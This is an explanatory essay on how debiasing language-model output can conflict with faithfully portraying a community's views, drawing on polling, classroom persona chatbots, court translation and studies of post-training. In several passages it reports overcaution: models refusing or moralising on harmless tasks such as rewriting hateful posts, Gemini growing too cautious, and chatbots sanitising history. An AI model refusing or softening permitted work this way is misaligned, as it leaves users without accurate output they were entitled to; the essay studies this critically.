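# When removing bias from AI output conflicts with representing a community faithfully

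## Three cases and the background they need

People increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to speak for other people. Researchers ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to answer surveys as members of some community. Teachers set up chatbots that talk as historical figures, and many people use language models to translate. The companies that build these models also train them to avoid prejudice and to take no side on disputed questions. This training is usually compatible with representing people accurately, but the two conflict when the people a model speaks for hold a contested view, meaning one that some people hold sincerely and others regard as prejudiced, harmful or wrong. Toning the view down misstates what those people think, while reproducing it exactly may demean the people it is about.

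Here, fidelity means how closely a portrayal matches what a group thinks and how its members differ from one another. Debiasing means any change to data, training, prompts or output that aims to reduce prejudice, stereotype or political slant, though people disagree about what counts as bias.

Four parties have a stake in each output. The represented group are the people whose views the system states, simulates or translates. The affected group are the people those views are about, or who are harmed when somebody repeats them. The other two parties are the person who asked and any later audience who will read the result without having asked for it.

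| Case | Represented group | Affected group | Who asked | Later audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers on same-sex marriage | Members of a conservative religious community | Gay and lesbian people, some of them inside the community | A pollster | Clients, journalists and legislators who read the results |
| Chatbot that speaks as a segregationist politician of the 1960s | The politician and the voters he spoke for | Black Americans, among them pupils in the class | A teacher | The pupils and their parents |
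| Translation of a witness statement that contains an ethnic slur | The witness, and anyone whose words the witness repeats | The ethnic group that the slur names | A court | Judge, jury, lawyers and later readers of the record |

### The pollster

The pollster prompts a model to answer as several hundred conservative believers instead of interviewing real ones. The pollster can check the answers against PRRI's *Mapping Support for LGBTQ Rights Across the 50 States* (2026), which draws on interviews with more than 22,000 American adults throughout 2025. PRRI found that 65% of Americans supported same-sex marriage, compared with 47% of Latter-day Saints, 37% of white evangelical Protestants and 19% of Jehovah's Witnesses.

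A softened output would move towards the national figure or replace the answers with polite remarks about respecting every view. The pollster's clients would then believe that the community had changed its mind when it had not, and its members could fairly complain that the output had replaced their views with someone else's.

An exact output causes a different harm. If the model invents several hundred believers, many will give reasons why gay couples should not marry, some of them harshly. This adds several hundred new texts against gay people that no human wrote or stands behind. An attempt at exactness can also fail in a cruder way if the model always answers as the typical white evangelical, because it will then oppose same-sex marriage every time and leave out the 37% who support it. Those supporters are an internal minority, meaning members of a community who reject its dominant view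 or are burdened by it. Among Latter-day Saints, 47% support same-sex marriage, so it is a stretch to say that community has a dominant view.

### The teacher

Classroom chatbots of this kind already exist, with some supervision. Education Week (2025) described one that played Agatha Christie and declined to answer a question about Marvel films because they came after her lifetime. The teacher in this case wants pupils to interview a chatbot playing a man who publicly defended racial separation and won votes by doing so.

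Historical Figures Chat, an app from 2023, offered conversations with thousands of dead people, and softening some of them produced false history. In The Washington Post's *AI Chatbot Mimics Anyone in History*, the simulated Heinrich Himmler has "come to regret the terrible acts" committed in his name, and the simulated Henry Ford attributes his reputation as an antisemite to "a few isolated incidents". The developer had softened them on purpose, with a decent motive. "We don't want to spread things that are hateful and harmful for society," he explained in JNS's *Controversial iPhone app lets you talk to historical figures including Hitler*.

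That app was early and crude, but later models show the same tendency. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) tested models on 500 contested events from 45 countries and found that the most common failure was sanitising, in which fluent, authoritative prose softened or left out the worst facts. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) reports that safety training also weakens a model's portrayal of immoral fictional characters. A segregationist softened in this way would come across as a cautious gradualist with concerns about local government, and pupils would struggle to understand why people had needed to march.

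The exact version portrays the politician accurately but may be badly suited to a classroom. It tells Black pupils in the first person why they should not be in the room, and it has a practised answer to every objection a fifteen-year-old can raise, whereas the historical politician had opponents who could answer him.

### The court

Suppose a witness states, in a language the court does not understand, that the defendant shouted an ethnic slur before striking someone. The slur may be the best evidence of motive, and translating it as "he insulted him" removes that evidence. If the slur was instead the witness's own word, softening it hides a prejudice that the defence would want to raise in cross-examination.

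Human court interpreters work under a strict rule against cleaning up what a witness says. The standards that the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida publishes for contract interpreters require a complete and accurate rendering that preserves the level of language, "without altering, omitting, or adding anything". The commentary on a similar code published by Fairfax County explains that the English record must reflect precisely what the person said, and that a person who speaks no English must stand on an equal footing with those who do.

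An exact translation still has drawbacks. It puts the slur into the record, in front of the victim and anyone who later reads the transcript. And because slurs rarely have exact counterparts in other languages, even a careful translation can be harsher or milder than the original.

### How a language model comes to speak as somebody

Developers build these systems in two stages. The first, pre-training, produces a base model. Developers feed the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the internet and only lightly curated, and have it predict each token from the ones before. Training adjusts the model to raise the sum of log *p*(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁) over the whole text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This rewards the model for matching what people wrote, whether or not it was true or decent.

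Matching what people wrote requires a rough model of the people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. To continue a quarrel on a web forum, it has to simulate the people quarrelling. A base model can therefore continue a text in the manner of a devout believer, a gay-rights campaigner or a segregationist, because its training data includes writing by all of them. It will also continue hate speech about as readily as it continues harmless text, such as a recipe.

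Developers therefore add a second stage, post-training. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) describes its usual components. In instruction tuning, developers train the base model further on pairs of requests and good replies, so that it learns to carry out an instruction, where a base model might just write more instructions. Some of the pairs match an offensive request with a refusal. In a later step, the model produces several replies to the same request, an evaluator, usually a person, marks the best one, and training makes similar replies more likely. Lyman and colleagues point out that this step also pulls the model towards the evaluators' own values. Marks and colleagues think of the result as a single refined character, the Assistant, but they are unsure how fully this describes the system.

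A persona prompt is text that tells a model whom to speak as. For a base model, the user writes the opening of a document and the model continues it. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) wrote the start of an interview in which an earlier exchange had established the participant's party or religion. A post-trained model instead gets a direct instruction to simulate such a participant. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model may simulate the Assistant playing the believer, which would make every believer a little like the Assistant. They also allow for a simpler explanation, that post-training may just narrow the range of outputs, with no character involved.

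Whatever the mechanism, post-training can make models much more likely to moralise. Lyman and colleagues gave 450 unfinished statements to twelve open models, six base models and their post-trained versions. In each statement, a speaker named their own group and another group, and said that they liked the other group, disliked it or felt neither way. The model had to supply the speaker's opinion. About 1% of the base models' completions contained moralising, compared with about 40% of the post-trained models' completions of the same statements. One post-trained model's completion praised the speaker for respecting people of Asian descent, then warned against generalising.

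Adding an instruction not to editorialise helped, but the content still differed. A third of the statements declared dislike, and about a third of the base models' completions contained something negative about the other group, compared with roughly 9% of the post-trained models' completions. Fewer than 1% of the post-trained completions contained anything harmful. This is a success for safety, but it fails to represent people who had just declared a dislike.

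The test was deliberately minimal, and better prompts solve some of the problems. In a second experiment by the same team, which asked for four words describing Democrats or Republicans, refusals nearly disappeared and the post-trained models mostly followed the instructions better. The shift in content is harder to remove. The post-trained models' descriptions were more positive and less extreme than the base models', and their extremity was further from that of real respondents' descriptions.

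More recent work suggests that the gap is not closing by itself. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), base models matched human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison, and the difference grew across successive generations of the Qwen family. *SimBench* (2025) found that base models tended to be more accurate on questions where people disagree widely, while instruction-tuned models showed the reverse pattern. Most products that a pollster, teacher or court would buy run on post-trained models, so these buyers are likely to get softened views unless somebody works to prevent it.

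### Two duties

The conflict is between two duties. One is to portray the represented group's views as strongly as its members hold them, and in the same proportions. The other is to produce nothing that demeans the affected group or spreads prejudice against it. When a view is itself demeaning, portraying it faithfully violates the second duty. A system can partly meet either duty, and can trade some of one for some of the other, but it cannot fully meet both.

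Both duties appear in a single rulebook. OpenAI (2025), in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, bars slurs, insults and any language that demeans or dehumanises a protected group. The same document tells the model to translate text that a user supplies even where the output would otherwise break the content rules, and to play a role without imposing an objective point of view on it. (OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a further revision in August 2026, mainly on other matters.)

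The court's request fits the translation exception well enough. The teacher's request is harder to accommodate. The rule on hateful content allows educational material only where the treatment is objective and does not endorse or legitimise the hatred, but a segregationist speaking in character endorses segregation, as the role requires. The rule also outranks the guidance on role-play, so under a cautious reading of the document, the teacher would get a softened version of the politician.

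*When Personas Become Harmful* (2026) shows the trade-off in one example. A model playing the descendant of a Wehrmacht officer had to react to a controversial statement about Germany's defence industry, with separate controls for safety and for adherence to the persona. With safety high and adherence low, the reply hedged ("on the other hand") and took no clear position. With the controls reversed, it was aggressively nationalist and included the line "Let them tremble". A balanced setting gave a definite opinion that mentioned "maintaining our place" and commitments to peace. The balanced reply is the most presentable, but only because it gives the speaker different opinions. Since the persona is invented, there is no way to check whether those opinions are closer to what such a person would think. A similar adjustment to the pollster's believers would show up as an error, because their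 opinions can be checked.

I think a chatbot that reports a view without asserting it is not to blame for that view, just as an interpreter who repeats a slur has insulted nobody. This makes the court's case a much weaker example of the dilemma. It does less to answer the teacher's worry, because what a Black pupil hears and what a classmate learns to repeat depend on the words and the setting, and only partly on whether the chatbot means them.

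### Two simpler problems

Some failures look like this conflict but don't involve one. The most common is a factual error about a group. For example, Grief-Albert and colleagues found that the post-trained models they tested exaggerated the differences in opinion between American political, economic and religious groups about twofold. Correcting this error would make the portrayal both more accurate and less of a caricature, which is consistent with both duties.

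The same goes for a chatbot that played Anne Frank on SchoolAI, a platform for classroom chatbots. When asked who had killed her, it answered that she had died of illness in a concentration camp, then talked about building a better future. SchoolAI's *Strengthening ethical AI in classrooms* (2025) traces the evasion to instructions to keep replies short and stay in character. The company's remedy was a fuller answer with a note, outside the character's speech, that names the Nazi regime. Neither the people represented nor the people affected had an interest in keeping the old answer.

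A plain request for abuse is simple for the opposite reason. It doesn't ask the model to portray anyone's views, so refusing doesn't make a portrayal less faithful. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user enjoys taunting a schoolmate for being gay and has run out of ideas. The case becomes difficult if the same user asks for the taunts as a school bully would phrase them, for a story. That request has the same form as the teacher's, and a model given only the text may be unable to distinguish them.

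## What counts as bias and what debiasing changes

People use "bias" for at least four faults. A critic who called the pollster's softened portrayals of believers biased would mean something different from a critic who said the same of harsh portrayals.

Factual error is the gap between what a system reports about a group and what careful measurement finds. If a model estimates support for a view at 50% and a good survey finds 60%, the error is −10 percentage points. Statisticians call these errors bias when they are consistently in the same direction.

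Unequal error is a difference in accuracy between groups. If a model comes within 3 points for city dwellers but misses by 15 for farmers, it represents farmers worse, even when its average error looks acceptable.

A portrayal can be demeaning or stereotyped without containing a false statement. A chatbot that brings up crime whenever a user mentions one particular nationality demeans people of that nationality, even if every crime figure it gives is correct.

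Political slant is a tendency to favour one side of a dispute. It is probably the hardest of the four to measure, because the sides disagree about where the middle is.

### Two communities

Suppose communities A and B are the same size, and good surveys find that 60% of A and 20% of B hold a contested view. A developer worries that the model links A with an ugly opinion. The table compares the true figures with three others the model might report.

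| Reported for A | Reported for B | Error for A | Error for B | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | none | none | 40 points |
| 40% | 40% | 20 points too low | 20 points too high | none |
| 20% | 20% | 40 points too low | none | none |
| 100% | 0% | 40 points too high | 20 points too low | 100 points |

Reporting 40% for both communities removes the difference between them and makes each figure wrong by 20 points. The errors are equally large, so neither community fares worse than the other, and they cancel out, so a pollster who checks only the combined total of 40% won't notice them. But the report attributes the contested view to twice as many members of B as hold it, and they may well find that insulting.

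Reporting 20% for both removes the suspicion from A. B's figure is right, but A's is 40 points too low. This error can also hurt people the developer meant to protect. If the view is hostile to gay people, gay members of A will badly underestimate how many of their neighbours hold it.

In the last row, every simulated member gives the community's majority answer, like the pollster's typical evangelical, and the minority in each community vanishes.

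### Where debiasing loses information

Developers can try to reduce bias by changing the training text, the training process, or a finished model's prompts and output. Any of these changes can also remove a group's views, but some losses are easier to reverse than others.

The earliest debiasing step is data filtering, in which developers discard documents or sentences that contain words on a list or that a classifier rates as too toxic. The model never learns from the discarded text, so if that text was the main record of how a group talks, no later prompt can recover it.

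Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters over five samples of web text, each of about 100,000 documents, and counted the mentions of known people that each filter removed. The word list behind C4, a widely used training corpus, removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. A second list, meant to catch hate speech, matched "blacks", "married to" and "of white", which appear in many harmless sentences. The three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of the mentions for every group, so the effect of any one filter may be small. The study counted only mentions of people, so it doesn't show whose writing the filters removed.

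*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) reports that filters can misread dialect, local idioms and reclaimed slurs, which are insults that the insulted group has adopted for its own use. For example, a filter may flag a gay man who calls himself queer as well as someone who shouts the word at him. Later steps can also do damage. Further training on inoffensive text can flatten style, and some systems translate a text into English, remove the offensive content and translate it back, which can erase meanings that depend on the culture. The survey includes no new experiments, and several of the studies it cites on this point date from 2021. It lists the suppression of legitimate dialect and identity-related speech as an unsolved problem.

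Preference training, in which evaluators choose between replies, changes how likely a model is to give each reply. In the usual idealised account, a reply that had probability *p*₀ ends up with a probability proportional to *p*₀ × exp(*r*/β), where *r* is the reward implied by the evaluators' choices and β sets how closely the model must stay to its starting point. Suppose a base model voices the contested view for 60% of A's simulated members and 20% of B's, matching the true rates exactly. Suppose also that the evaluators' preference for milder replies divides the odds of the contested one by six. A's odds fall from 60:40 to 10:40, and B's from 20:80 to about 3:80. The model now voices the view for 20% of A's simulated members and 4% of B's.

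The evaluators' preference for pleasant replies shrank a difference of 40 points to 16, though no evaluator meant to misreport either community. A remains above B, and anyone who knew the factor of six could work back to the true figures. In practice nobody knows the factor, and it will vary from question to question.

Refusal training removes whole answers. If a model refuses to speak for 30 of the 60 people in A who hold the view, and the pollster drops the refusals, 30 of the remaining 70 respondents hold it. The pollster then reports 43% instead of 60%, even though every remaining answer matches the view of the person the model is speaking for.

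Refusals also fall unevenly across groups. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful posts without the abuse while keeping their meaning, a task that ought to be safe. The models refused or added moral advice in about 3% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. Im and colleagues then divided each subject's share of the refusals by its share of all the posts, so a ratio above 1 means that posts on that subject were refused more often than average. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but 0.81 for gender and sex. The models would therefore tend to give less help to someone cleaning up abuse of a religious minority than to someone cleaning up abuse of women.

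Part of that pattern may come from differences in toxicity, since the models refused posts more often when they were more toxic and the ratio does not adjust for this. Most of the models were also small, and they are now old. These factors are less likely to explain the differences between languages. One model refused more than 40% of Spanish posts, while another refused 0.44% of Chinese ones. When Im and colleagues had English posts translated into Chinese, rewritten in Chinese and translated back, refusals by GPT-4o mini fell from 11.78% to 1.09%. The process is unlikely to have made the posts less hateful by enough to explain that drop.

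Diversity instructions are applied after training and tell a model to show a range of people or to ignore group membership. They don't change what the model has learned, so removing them makes that information available again, but users usually can't see the instructions, let alone remove them.

In February 2024, Google's attempt to build diversity into its Gemini chatbot led it to produce images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and, as Gizmodo (2024) reported, apparently refuse to depict white people. Google paused the feature's images of people three weeks after launch. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), a senior vice president conceded that some images were "inaccurate or even offensive". He gave two causes, quoted in Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*: the effort to show a range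 of people had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and the model had become too cautious about harmless prompts. Showing a range of people corrects a stereotype when a user asks for a picture of doctors, but in pictures of Hitler's army it produced a factual error and put members of a group the Nazis persecuted into Nazi uniform. Critics, including Elon Musk, also saw political slant and called the company "woke", according to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024).

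### When treating groups differently is correct

Gemini's images prompted the more general question of whether models can recognize when a difference between groups matters. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) call this ability difference awareness. They reviewed 37 published tests of bias in language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. A model that ignored group membership could get full marks on those 32. By that standard, the correct report on communities A and B is more biased than one that gives 40% for both.

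Wang and colleagues built eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Four sets concern facts, such as the religious make-up of countries or American employment law. In these sets, treating groups differently is correct when the facts or the law differ. For example, a shop that bans headwear may refuse to allow an applicant's baseball cap but has to make reasonable allowance for a hijab. The other four sets concern values, and the right answer depends on a principle that Wang and colleagues state. One principle is that an insulting assumption does more harm when it matches an existing stereotype. Another is that people should not profit from the customs of a group that their own group has dominated. Under that principle, a white American, but not a Lakota contestant, should avoid wearing a war bonnet in a costume contest with a cash prize.

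In half of each set, the right answer singles out one group. In the other half it treats both alike: anybody may wear a tiara to the same contest. This pairing catches models that have merely learned to answer "the same" or "different" every time. Wang and colleagues compute two scores:

- DiffAware = *A* / 1,000, where *A* is the number of correct answers to the 1,000 questions on which the groups differ.
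- CtxtAware = *A* / (*A* + *W*), where *W* is the number of times the model wrongly singled out a group on the other 1,000 questions.

Random guessing scores one third on both DiffAware and CtxtAware. A model that always singled out a group, and picked the correct one whenever there was one, would score 1 on DiffAware but 0.5 on CtxtAware.

Two of the ten models in the study scored 0.95 or above on older fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new measures, DiffAware and CtxtAware. More capable models did better on CtxtAware but no better on DiffAware.

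Wang and colleagues then added standard debiasing prompts to three of the larger models, such as a request to ensure that the answer "is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes". DiffAware fell in nearly every case. The drop was largest on questions of value, but models also got some factual questions wrong that they had answered correctly without the prompt. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged attention to difference raised DiffAware on the value questions, but they also led the models to differentiate between groups that they should have treated alike.

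Instruction tuning had improved both scores in the five models whose base versions were available, so these results don't show that post-training as a whole is harmful. The questions are largely American, and the value questions are open to dispute. A perfect score on one set requires a model to agree that employers should make a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts. Many Americans disagree and would see that score as evidence of political slant. Wang and colleagues accept that users may hold other values, and advise them to pick the sets that suit their purpose instead of averaging all eight.

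The models in that study date from 2024, but newer models have the same problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on the four value sets. They suspect that models can often recognise a relevant difference but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. Their remedy is to have the model decide whether a case calls for equal or different treatment before it answers. This produced the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 pairings of model and question set.

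However, the shortcut partly moved to the first step. Half the questions in every set call for different treatment, yet GPT-5.6 Luna classified 97% of the affirmative action questions that way and only 11% of the cultural appropriation questions. Supplying the correct classification barely improved the final answers on two of the four sets. Zhang and colleagues also made the models answer with a single letter and no explanation, so a model that can reason at length might do better.

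Training can improve these judgements too, but Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, found that it also made some of a model's explanations more harmful. They first asked Llama 3 8B, a small open model, whether answering a question correctly required recognising a difference between groups. It answered yes to 88.6% of prompts, although yes was correct for only about half. This is the reverse of the equal-treatment habit, which suggests that a model's answer depends a good deal on how one asks the question. They then trained the model on explanations written by another model, which improved its decisions. In their example of a harmful explanation, a Catholic diocese wants to favour Catholics when hiring a director of religious education. The original model wrongly but harmlessly answers that only qualifications should count. The trained model correctly allows the preference, then adds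 that "Catholics possess superior moral understanding".

Here, correcting a factual error produced a demeaning portrayal. Pan and colleagues repaired much of the damage by training the model again on safer explanations for the cases that had got worse. Accuracy finished at 68.8%, up from 39.0% at the start, and the number of worsened explanations fell by 72.6%. They describe taking the repair examples from the test questions, which probably exaggerates the drop in worsened explanations. A separate trial on 280 open-ended questions provides more convincing evidence. Appropriate answers rose from 39.8% to 77.5%, and refusals fell from 34.3% to 3.0%. Some of the conflict between accuracy and decency therefore comes from careless training, and more careful training can resolve it.

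### Accuracy as the test

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that researchers who simulate surveys should reduce the biases that make a simulation less accurate, rather than every social bias. About 90% of Fortune 500 executives were men in 2024, so a model that simulates equal numbers of men and women to avoid a stereotype gets the population wrong. A model that makes most American pharmacists male is also wrong, because 60% of pharmacists there are now women. The rule applies to prejudice too. If English people have a mistaken view of the French, a simulation of English people should reproduce it. Anthis and colleagues also ask researchers to state whether each bias they discuss raises accuracy, lowers it or has no clear effect.

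Under this rule the pollster would report 60% for A and 20% for B, which seems right for a pollster. But the rule ignores the affected group. A simulator that can voice a community's prejudice convincingly for research can do it just as well for a propagandist, and Anthis and colleagues mention political messages that appear to come from real people. They also cite critics who think that simulating participants conflicts with the basic values of research on human beings. They reply that hardly anyone proposes to replace human participants entirely. That is a fair reply about research, but it doesn't address the teacher's case of an accurately simulated segregationist.

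The rule also depends on how researchers measure accuracy. In the executives example, a model that always answers "male" gets the sex of 90% of individuals right. A model that answers "male" at random nine times in ten gets only 82% right (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The first model scores higher on this measure even though it leaves out every woman. If researchers instead measure the error in the overall proportion, the first model is off by 10 points and the second, on average, by none.

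## What makes a portrayal of a group faithful

A portrayal of a community can also get the totals right but leave people out, so members can reasonably ask for more than accuracy. They may want a portrayal to show how they differ from one another, to present their views as they would, or to come from someone accountable to them. A portrayal can meet any one of these standards without meeting the others.

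If a pollster simulates 100 white evangelical Protestants, 37 of them should support same-sex marriage to match PRRI's survey. In every row of the table except the last, nobody in the community had a say in the portrayal.

| Standard | A portrayal that meets only this standard |
|---|---|
| It matches the group's measured opinions | Exactly 37 support same-sex marriage, but all 37 give one identical reason and the other 63 give another, in phrases no evangelical would use. |
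| It preserves the group's internal variety | The 100 differ in reasons, tone and strength of feeling as much as real members do, but 63 support same-sex marriage and 37 oppose it. |
| Members recognise it as fair | All 100 make the same eloquent case against same-sex marriage. Members, including many who disagree with it, accept it as a fair statement of what their church holds. |
| Members authorised it, or somebody answers to them for it | An elected church council commissions a chatbot that says, in bland official prose, that every member agrees with the council. Members can vote the council out, but few recognise themselves in the chatbot. |

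A developer who checks only for variety won't notice that the totals in the second row are reversed. The usual measure of spread for a yes-or-no question is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share who say yes, and it is about 0.23 whether 37 or 63 of the believers support same-sex marriage.

### Recognition by members

In a 2011 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a test of recognition called the ideological Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal for judging whether a computer can pass for a human in conversation. Caplan, a libertarian, was replying to Paul Krugman, a liberal economist who had said that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't do the reverse. Caplan would pose as a liberal in a chat room with five liberals who held doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on who wasn't a liberal.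 Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers voting. If readers couldn't detect the impostor, he would get about a sixth of the votes, as he would if they guessed.

The judges in this design belong to the group the impostor imitates. That matters because outsiders may accept a caricature. One of Caplan's readers suspected that a liberal posing as a conservative would find it easier to fool other liberals than to fool conservatives. By the same reasoning, a developer whose staff includes few evangelicals shouldn't rely on the staff to judge simulated evangelicals.

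Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor, tried the ideological Turing test by writing out liberal arguments, and more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), he attributed this partly to his readers already knowing he was a libertarian and partly to his sparing use of aggressive rhetoric. If he was right about the rhetoric, softening the tone of a portrayal can make it less recognisable even when it keeps the arguments.

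Judges in the test assess each performance separately, so a model could pass 100 times with the same speech and show none of the variety within the group. Caplan also insisted on comparing like with like, such as intellectuals with intellectuals in the same field, so a model that can pass for a theologian may still misrepresent ordinary churchgoers. Members may also prefer a flattering portrayal to an accurate one, which is a problem when the view in question is ugly.

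### Authority to speak

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished four views of representation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out the standard each implies. On the descriptive view, a good representative resembles the people represented. On the symbolic view, the people accept the representative as standing for them, and on the substantive view, the representative's actions serve their interests. The formalistic view concerns how representatives gained their position and whether constituents can punish or remove them. It has no standard for how well a representative behaves, so the church council can have full authority and still describe its members badly.

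Measured opinion and internal variety are both forms of descriptive resemblance, and recognition is close to symbolic acceptance. The substantive view helps explain why people sympathetic to a community may want to soften its views when portraying it. A lobbyist who plays down believers' opposition to same-sex marriage before a hostile legislature may serve their interests well, but a pollster who does the same gives clients an inaccurate description of what believers think.

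Elections are only one source of authority. Charities, lobbyists and international organisations regularly speak for people who never voted for them. Jane Mansbridge, another political theorist whom the encyclopedia discusses, separates accountability through punishment from accountability in which representatives explain what they did and why. Believers can't vote out a language model, but a pollster can tell them which model and prompts produced the figures, show how the figures compare with real interviews, and respond to objections.

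A disclaimer probably achieves less. Townsend and Lupin discuss people whom audiences see as speaking for a group, even though neither they nor the group accept that they do. Audiences may keep seeing them that way however often they deny it. A chatbot labeled "simulation" could end up in the same position once somebody quotes its answers without the label.

In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, Alcoff (1991) asks whether it is ever valid to speak for other people, particularly those less privileged than oneself, and by what criteria. One of her opening cases is that of Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote in the first person as a Native woman. At a Montreal book fair in 1988, Native Canadian writers asked her to "move over" because her writing disempowered Native authors, and she agreed. As Alcoff reports it, their complaint would apply even if Cameron had got every detail right.

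In the other case, from 1989, Manuel Noriega overturned Panama's election. President Bush declared that the voice of the Panamanian people had spoken, and went on to plan an invasion. He may well have been right about how Panamanians had voted, but their votes did not authorise him to invade.

Handing the job to members doesn't fully solve the problem, because one evangelical adviser can't vouch for the other 99. According to the Clayman Institute for Gender Research, the philosopher Wendy Salkin warns that people who argue that members know their own group best may be assuming that all members share an essential identity. She also warns that this argument can leave members with the whole burden of explaining themselves.

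### Why a model may give an outsider's version

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that the usual way of training language models causes both misportrayal and flattening.

One argument that models misportray groups starts from the fact that web text rarely states who wrote it. A blind woman who writes about immigration seldom mentions that she is blind, so a model can't connect her opinions with blindness. When a text does mention blindness, its author may well be sighted. A model told to speak as a blind person therefore draws on what people write about blind people, much of which comes from sighted people.

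Suppose 60% of a group hold some view, outsiders write as if 90% did, and outsiders produce three quarters of the text that names the group. A model that blends this text in proportion will express the view 82.5% of the time (0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 60), even though it has copied its sources perfectly.

The argument about flattening seems weaker. In this argument, training rewards a model for predicting the likeliest text, so common answers crowd out those of smaller subgroups, such as Black women among women. But the usual training loss is cross-entropy, −Σ *p* log *q*, where *p* is the true share of each answer and *q* is the probability the model gives it. If a group splits 60:40, a model that matches the split has a loss of 0.67, while a model that gives the majority's answer 99% of the time has a loss of 1.85. Pre-training therefore penalises a model for ignoring the minority, and post-training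 looks like the likelier cause of flattening.

To try to rule out this explanation, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson included Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, a model whose developers had removed moralising replies from its training data. Its portrayals of groups were also flat. But the model had still been trained further on sample replies, so its results don't show what a base model would do.

The team recruited 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities based on race, gender, race and gender together, age or disability. They collected answers from people describing their own group and from outsiders imitating it. They also told four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two small open ones, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored and Llama-2-Chat) to speak from the perspective of each identity, and sampled 100 answers per identity from each source. Some questions asked what life was like as a member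 of the group, and others asked about politics or had people judge or reword short messages. Everyone answered in their own words.

The team then used six measures, such as shared vocabulary and similarity of meaning, to see whether each model's answers were closer to the members' or to the outsiders'. With four models, this gave 24 comparisons for each identity. On the question about life in America, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Two political questions gave 48 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were closer to the outsiders' in 32 of them for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and members of Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. This pattern did not appear in the tasks of judging and rewording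 messages, because identity made little difference to the answers.

GPT-4 produced a crude example when portraying a person with impaired vision discussing immigration. The simulated person explained that they could not fully see "the images of crowds at the border".

Judging by the high count for White people, the distortion doesn't affect only disadvantaged groups. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson suggest that White Americans seldom mention their own race, while other people do mention it. The distortion may therefore depend on who writes about whom. The researchers still consider it more harmful for groups that others have historically spoken for. Relatives and carers of autistic people, for example, have often pressed for medical treatment, while autistic people's own wish for accommodation and less stigma went unheard. The study did not cover religion, but outsiders write a great deal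 about conservative evangelicals, so the pollster has reason to worry about the same distortion.

All four models also gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure of diversity. Across 100 answers on a five-point scale, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the points. The models' non-binary personas kept describing how hard it is when people ignore their pronouns, whereas one real participant used both he/him and they/them and called the matter "a bit complicated".

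Some remedies helped a little. Giving the model a name such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man", usually moved its answers closer to those of Black participants, though it helped less with White personas. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes output more random, turned GPT-4's sentences into nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's. For developers who only want a wide range of ideas, random personas with details such as a pet cat and a favourite meal mostly worked better than personas based on race or gender. Random personas also avoid the "Hey girl!" that GPT-4 often opens with when told to answer as a Black woman.

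These models date from 2023, and counting significant differences doesn't show how large the differences were. Later studies suggest that newer models have the same problem. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) collected six self-descriptions from each of 126 Americans. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 write as 1,512 personas matched to the participants at four levels of detail, from race alone to a full profile with occupation and relationship status. The characteristic words of the Hispanic personas included "heritage", "vibrant" and "abuela" (grandmother), while the Hispanic participants wrote about "people", "work" and "day".

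The set-up explains part of this contrast, because the prompts named a race and the questions to the participants did not. It can't explain all of it, since the prompts for White personas also named a race, and those personas used plain words such as "town" and "hiking". The minority personas were also too cheerful. On an automatic measure of positive tone, the Hispanic personas averaged 0.81 and the Hispanic participants 0.48. Debiasing that makes a portrayal nicer would have made this one less faithful.

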